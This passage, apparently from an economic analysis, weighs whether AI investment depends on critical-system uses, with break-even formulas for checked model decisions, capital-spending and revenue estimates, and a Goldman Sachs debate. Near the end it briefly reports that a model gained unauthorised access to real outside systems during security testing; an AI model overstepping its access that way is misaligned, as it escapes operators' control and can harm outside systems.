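For decisions about people, the second complaint is more convincing. A benefits agency has no monitor to fall back on, and the AI Act requires extensive documentation from its supplier but no outside check of the error rate on the agency's own cases. A yearly audit of a few thousand randomly chosen decisions, with results for each affected group, would protect claimants better than much of that paperwork. New York could try something similar by adding measured errors to the reports that utilities already have to file.

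## Do the investment cases for AI depend on its use in critical systems?

Most investment cases for AI don't depend on its use in critical systems. Investors expect returns mainly from programming, office work and consumer products, though driverless transport is a clear exception. To repay the trillions of dollars going into data centres, AI companies would need many times their present revenue, and some analysts doubt that easy work can bring in that much. But most of the hard, well-paid work a model could do is outside critical systems, where one expensive mistake can cancel the savings from thousands of good decisions.

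### One operator's sum

Suppose a grid company lets a model decide outage requests. Each decision saves s dollars of staff time, after the company has paid for the model. A check costs c dollars per decision and catches a share d of the model's errors, and an error that gets through costs L dollars on average. If the model's error rate is e, using it pays when

s > c + e × (1 − d) × L

With a saving of $20, a loss of $1 million and no check, the error rate has to be below 20 ÷ 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000. A $5 check that catches 99% of errors raises the limit to

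(20 − 5) ÷ (0.01 × 1,000,000) = 0.0015, or 15 in 10,000

The company gives up a quarter of its saving, but the model can then make 75 times as many errors before the company loses money. The most accurate agent in the Princeton tests failed about one task in five, though those tasks had little in common with routine outage requests.

The result depends on the quality of the check as well as its price.

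| Check | Cost per decision | Errors it catches | Highest error rate that still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | 2 in 100,000 |
| Independent software | $5 | 99% | 150 in 100,000 |
| Careful human review | $15 | 90% | 5 in 100,000 |
| Quick human approval | $5 | 50% | 3 in 100,000 |
| Slow but inattentive review | $15 | 50% | 1 in 100,000 |

A check raises the error rate that a business case can tolerate only if the share of errors it catches is larger than the share of the saving it uses up. The inattentive reviewer costs three-quarters of the saving and catches half of the errors, so the model's error rate would have to be half of what would be acceptable with no check. Human approval is therefore a weak basis for a business case unless the reviewers are unusually good.

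The formula leaves out the mistakes people already make. If engineers working without AI cause a $1 million loss once in 20,000 decisions, replacing them avoids $50 of expected loss per decision. An unchecked model could then make such a mistake in 7 of every 100,000 decisions without losing money overall.

Real savings may also be much smaller than $20. CAISO's reviewers spend about three and a half minutes on each outage request, which is worth less than $6 at $100 an hour. If each error cost $1 million, a model that saved all of that time would break even at about six errors per million requests.

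A larger problem is that an operator counts only the losses it has to pay for. Many American utilities owe their customers little for a blackout, and a benefits agency that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money. A deployment can therefore save the operator money and still do more harm than good. When an insurer excludes generative AI from its coverage, the operator has to bear some of the loss itself, so its calculation includes a little more of the harm to the public.

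### What $7.6 trillion would have to earn

The investment case for the AI industry as a whole starts with the cost of its computers. In *Tracking Trillions*, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) put capital spending on AI chips, data centres and power at about $7.6 trillion between 2026 and 2031, with annual spending rising from $765 billion to $1.6 trillion. They call the figure a baseline for testing assumptions, not a forecast. Both work at the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, part of the investment bank.

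They start with Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's data-centre sales and work out what else those chips would need. The main assumptions are:

- Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on computing.
- A chip costs $80,500, including its share of the server, and draws 3 kilowatts.
- A data centre costs $15 million per megawatt, and new power supply costs $2,500 per kilowatt.
- Existing buildings provide 15% of the space in 2026 and 30% in 2031.

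At those prices, each chip needs roughly $50,000 of new building and $9,000 of power supply, so more than half of the money goes to chips. The chips typically last four to six years, compared with about 20 for a building. Lee and Greenbaum find that small differences in how long chips last can change the total by hundreds of billions of dollars. Their method doesn't estimate demand for this computing.

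The revenue that would repay the spending takes one more step. Suppose the owners recover the $7.6 trillion over ten years, and half of every dollar of revenue is left after running costs. They would need

$7.6 trillion ÷ 10 ÷ 0.5 = about $1.5 trillion a year

This only returns the money, with no profit on it. Other terms give higher figures.

| Terms | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| Ten years, 50% margin, no return | $1.5 trillion |
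| The same, with a 10% annual return | $2.5 trillion |
| Ten years, 30% margin, no return | $2.5 trillion |
| Three-fifths of the money recovered in five years (chips) and the rest in 20, 50% margin, no return | $2.1 trillion |
| Five years, 50% margin, no return | $3.0 trillion |

Ten years is a generous period for equipment that may be obsolete after five. Some data-centre leases also last much longer than customers' contracts. Oracle has disclosed $248 billion of leases that run for 15 to 19 years, while its customers' contracts often run for five, according to Fortune (2026).

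Actual spending is keeping up with the baseline. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. That total includes some spending unrelated to AI but leaves out every other company.

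Ben Snider, another Goldman analyst, calculated in January 2026 that the big technology companies would need more than $1 trillion of annual profit to maintain their usual returns. Edwards (2026) reported in *AI may generate only half the profit needed to justify the investment* that the consensus forecast for their 2026 profit was $450 billion. At the time, analysts expected the companies to spend an average of $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027. Spending in 2026 has since gone far beyond that average, so the profit they need has probably risen too.

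### What AI companies earn now

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. It hadn't grown in two months, and the quarter was nearly 20% below the company's projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Bloomberg, cited in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), which is equivalent to about $67 billion a year.

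Together, the two companies are earning about $117 billion a year, or one-thirteenth of the $1.5 trillion. The real gap is smaller, because Google, Microsoft and Meta also earn money from AI, much of it through products such as search and advertising, where they don't report it separately. But adding up every company's AI revenue could count some sales twice, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

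Revenue growth matters more than the present gap. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times its revenue a year earlier. If Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue only doubled each year, it would pass $1.5 trillion in a little under four years. Growth could be slower than that, as it was when OpenAI's revenue stayed flat for two months in the autumn, although that is a short time to judge from.

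### "What $1tn problem will AI solve?"

In June 2024, Goldman Sachs expected about $1 trillion of AI spending over the following years. Jim Covello, the bank's head of equity research, told Nathan and Grimberg (2024) in *Gen AI* that AI would have to solve "extremely complex and important problems" to earn a proper return, and that it wasn't designed to do so.

Covello's argument began with cost. The internet was cheap from the start, and Amazon could undercut bookshops because it didn't need shops. AI, by contrast, was replacing low-wage work with very expensive technology. Goldman's own analysts had found that AI could update the historical data in their company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost. He doubted that the cost would fall far enough, since Nvidia had no serious competitor.

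He also thought savings from routine work wouldn't last. If one company uses AI to cut costs, its competitors can do the same, and customers end up with lower prices. AI would therefore have to do something that companies couldn't do before, and he saw no sign of that.

Covello never said that the trillion-dollar problem had to be in a critical system. That conclusion also assumes that mistakes in complex work are expensive, and that expensive mistakes happen mainly in places like control rooms. Both assumptions are weak. Programming is complex, but tests usually catch mistakes before they cost much. A bad valuation in a takeover can cost a bank hundreds of millions of dollars without endangering anyone.

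Two years later, Covello discussed the subject again with George Lee, who co-wrote *Tracking Trillions*. In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), he conceded that consumers had taken up AI much faster than he had expected and that the technology had made "incredible progress". He had also expected the big cloud companies to cut their spending if their shares did badly, but they spent more even though their shares lagged.

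Covello was still at least as sceptical about the economics. Most consumers used free versions, so the revenue had to come from businesses, and most businesses weren't yet making or saving money with AI. The profits were going to the chipmakers at the expense of their customers. He didn't think this could continue for ever, though he had already been wrong once about how long it could last.

Lee agreed that the spending would be hard to repay. He expected AI companies to spend $7 trillion to $8 trillion, and thought they could take over one existing source of profit after another, such as advertising, and still not earn a sufficient return. He thought AI would have to create new markets, as earlier technologies had.

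But Lee thought Covello was judging too early. Generative AI had been on sale for three and a half years, and agents that write code had taken off only at the end of 2025. The independent model companies had already reached revenue that the cloud companies took 15 to 17 years to reach. Lee also saw large productivity gains at startups that had built their work around AI from the beginning, and hoped bigger companies would eventually catch up.

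Lee says adoption is slow partly because AI is "probabilistic versus deterministic", so companies need time to build new controls before they can rely on it. He expects them to overcome this. An ordinary company can do so by tolerating a few mistakes, but the operator of a chlorine pump needs a monitor, a fallback and test evidence, so adoption there should take longer.

Lee also noted that programming is probably the best application for AI because it is "a verifiable domain", and that other fields may be harder. In the break-even formula, automated tests for code make c small and d large, and L stays small because a programmer can throw away a bad attempt. A model that fails half the time can therefore still be worth paying for. A disputed benefit claim has none of these advantages, since checking it takes a skilled person nearly as long as deciding it.

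Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the AI Investment Landscape* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Covello still said only chipmakers were making money, but he thought AI could become one of the most transformative technologies of our lifetime. Anthropic's figures are partial evidence against his claim about profits. Nolan reports that the company had an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion for the first half of the year, about 10% of revenue, and $3.9 billion of cash from operations. The adjusted profit excludes shares given to staff and non-cash charitable donations. With those included, the company had an operating loss of $693 million.

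Anthropic could make a healthy profit without data centres repaying their owners, because it buys most of its computing from other companies. Mowshowitz puts its commitments for future computing at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If its revenue stops growing, some of its suppliers may not recover what they spent.

### Which investment cases assume critical uses?

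Anthropic makes the largest claim about future revenue. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) explains that the company can define its market as the value of all the labour its models could replace, in fields such as law, accounting, engineering and outsourced office work. The required revenue of $1.5 trillion is only 5% of that market, but companies won't pay as much for AI as they pay people. If AI costs a fifth as much as the labour it replaces, it would have to replace $7.5 trillion worth of work, a quarter of the market, to bring in that revenue.

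Revenue so far is consistent with this. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) links Anthropic's profitable AI sales to Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers.

Goldman Sachs' *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (2026) contains the clearest investment case that does assume critical use. It estimates that robotaxis and driverless heavy trucks could disrupt about $440 billion of existing American markets. This assumes the vehicles run without safety drivers, because a taxi with a safety driver saves no wages. Waymo's safety record makes that assumption more plausible for taxis in mapped cities than for trucks on icy motorways. The $440 billion is the size of the markets at risk, not a forecast of AI revenue, and the driving software differs from the language models behind most of the current spending.

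| Investment case | Where the money would come from | Does it need critical systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's $30 trillion market | Replacing office and professional labour | Mostly not, though some engineering work affects plants |
| Claude Code | Programming | No, though some of the code may end up in controllers |
| Consumer chatbots | Subscriptions; most users pay nothing | No |
| Advertising, software and cybersecurity | Taking over existing profits | Mostly not |
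| Robotaxis and driverless trucks | Replacing drivers | Yes, with autonomous action |

The entries for engineering and programming are less clear-cut than they look, because generative AI can reach critical systems indirectly. A vendor would record an engineer who asks a chatbot for pump-control code as an ordinary office customer, but the code may run a pump for decades. Some revenue therefore already comes from critical systems, and nobody has separated it out.

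Some public spending is meant for direct control. Microsoft's $60 million partnership with the US Department of Energy covers reactor automation as well as licensing paperwork. That is about 0.035% of the $170 billion in capital spending Microsoft expects in 2026. Makers of turbines and control equipment may make a different case to their investors, since critical systems are most of their business.

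Investors in Anthropic are more likely to see autonomy in real systems described as a risk. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes says an agent's failure is an operational risk that grows with the agent's autonomy and access and could lead to lawsuits and tighter regulation. According to Nolan, Anthropic's filing discloses that its model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing. A vendor might therefore refuse some critical work because a single accident could cost more than the contract is worth.

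### Could AI pay for itself without them?

The best argument that AI companies need high-stakes work is based on competition from cheaper models. Covello recommends that businesses send simple, high-volume tasks to cheap models, including free ones they can run themselves, and keep the most expensive models for tasks where failure is costly. If many businesses do this, the leading companies will earn little from routine work and will depend on customers who will pay a lot for fewer errors.

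Such customers could pay well for a better model. Suppose one lowers the error rate from 15 to 5 in 10,000 decisions. If the grid company loses $1 million from each uncaught error and its check catches 99% of errors, the improvement is worth $10 per decision. It is worth only ten cents per decision to a shop that has no check and loses $100 per mistake.

However, Covello's example of a demanding customer is a hedge fund that builds financial models. Law firms, drug companies and chip designers also need to avoid expensive mistakes, and they can adopt a better model without asking a safety regulator. High-stakes work may be essential to the leading AI companies' profits, but critical systems are a small part of that work, and adoption there is slow.

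Control rooms also involve too few decisions to matter much to the investment case. CAISO handles 700 outage requests a day, or about 255,000 a year. If a model saved $20 on each and the vendor kept the whole saving, it would earn about $5 million a year. Reaching $1.5 trillion that way would take almost 300,000 grid operators of CAISO's size.

Saving labour is only part of the value. A model that helped a grid carry more power through existing lines, or prevented one large blackout, could be worth far more than the reviewers' time. Hospitals are a bigger exception, because health care employs many skilled people and involves a huge number of decisions. Even there, a vendor can earn a good deal from writing letters, coding bills and summarising records before its model is used to choose anyone's treatment.

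It is uncertain whether office work alone can provide enough revenue. In the 2024 Goldman report, the economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to affect less than 5% of all work tasks within ten years, mostly tasks that are purely mental. He doubted that it would soon do much for transport, manufacturing or mining, where the work involves the physical world. Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs expected AI to eventually automate 25% of tasks, partly because he thought costs would fall. The investment will probably fail if Acemoglu is right, even with a few grid contracts, but if Briggs is right it could succeed with hardly any autonomous control of equipment.

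Poor reliability may not be what is holding businesses back. Covello wrote in May 2026 that models were already capable enough for successful business use, and that the main obstacles were badly organised data and expensive ways of combining models. That judgement is about ordinary companies and would apply poorly to a waterworks, where even a model with perfect data would need a cutoff as a backup.

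### How much of the value does advice earn?

An operator can benefit from a model without giving it full authority. Suppose an engineer spends $30 worth of time on each request, and each uncaught model error costs $1 million. With a model's summary, she needs half as long, which saves $15, and she still runs her own study, so she catches nine out of ten of the model's errors. If the model decides alone, the operator saves the full $30 but catches none of the errors.

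| Model's error rate | Net gain per request from advice | Net gain from autonomous action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 | −$70 |
| 1 in 50,000 | $13 | $10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $14 | $20 |
| 1 in a million | $14.90 | $29 |

Advice is the better choice until the model makes fewer than about one error in 60,000 decisions. Even with an almost perfect model, advice earns about half of what autonomy would. With advice, the company also keeps staff who can do the job when the model is unavailable, a benefit the table doesn't include.

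The comparison favours advice partly because the engineer is careful. If she relied on the summary and caught only half of the errors, advice would lose $35 per request at the highest error rate in the table and earn only $5 at one error in 50,000, which is less than autonomy would earn. Advice also can't earn much where people are too slow to use it. A robotaxi can't wait for a person to decide whether to brake, so vendors in that market have to prove that their systems can act alone.

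Approved action is harder to rank. It saves more time than advice because the model prepares the whole decision, but the reviewer probably catches fewer errors. If approval saved $25 per request and caught half the errors, it would lose $25 per request at an error rate of one in 10,000 and gain $15 at one in 50,000. At the lower error rate it does better than both alternatives in the table, so an operator with a fairly reliable model could reasonably choose it after measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

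### Cheaper models and expensive checks

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Covello's 2024 doubt about falling costs now looks mistaken, at least for work of a fixed difficulty.

Buyers gain from this directly, but sellers may not. Fortune more modestly estimates that competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is lowering the price of running AI by 30% to 50% a year. If prices fall by 40%, a seller has to sell 67% more to earn the same revenue, and more than three times as much to double it. So far, customers have bought enough extra AI for revenue to grow very fast. Lee and Greenbaum's baseline similarly assumes that people use more computing as it gets cheaper. If customers eventually have all they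 need, lower prices will reduce the industry's revenue.

For a critical system, the price of the model may be the smallest part of the total cost. Suppose a waterworks pays 30 cents for each of its 500 daily decisions. To test each version of the model, it also pays experts $20 to check each of 30,000 answers, or $600,000 in total. If the provider replaces the model every four months, each version makes about 60,000 decisions, so testing adds $10 per decision. A 13-fold fall in the price of the model would save about 28 cents per decision.

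Cheaper AI lowers some testing costs, such as those for running simulations and replaying old requests. Where software can judge the results, assurance may become much cheaper, as it has in programming. But experts still have to decide what counts as a correct answer in unclear cases, and their wages aren't falling 13-fold a year as AI prices are.

The waterworks could cut testing costs to about $3.30 per decision by keeping one tested version for a full year. That would save more than $6 per decision, which is more than any discount on a 30-cent model could save. A vendor could also spread the cost of testing among its customers. If 100 similar waterworks used the same frozen version and the same test results, each would pay about ten cents per decision for testing over four months, plus the cost of checking local differences. The vendor could then sell a tested system that a cheaper rival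 couldn't match just by releasing a better model, but all 100 customers would have the same undiscovered faults.
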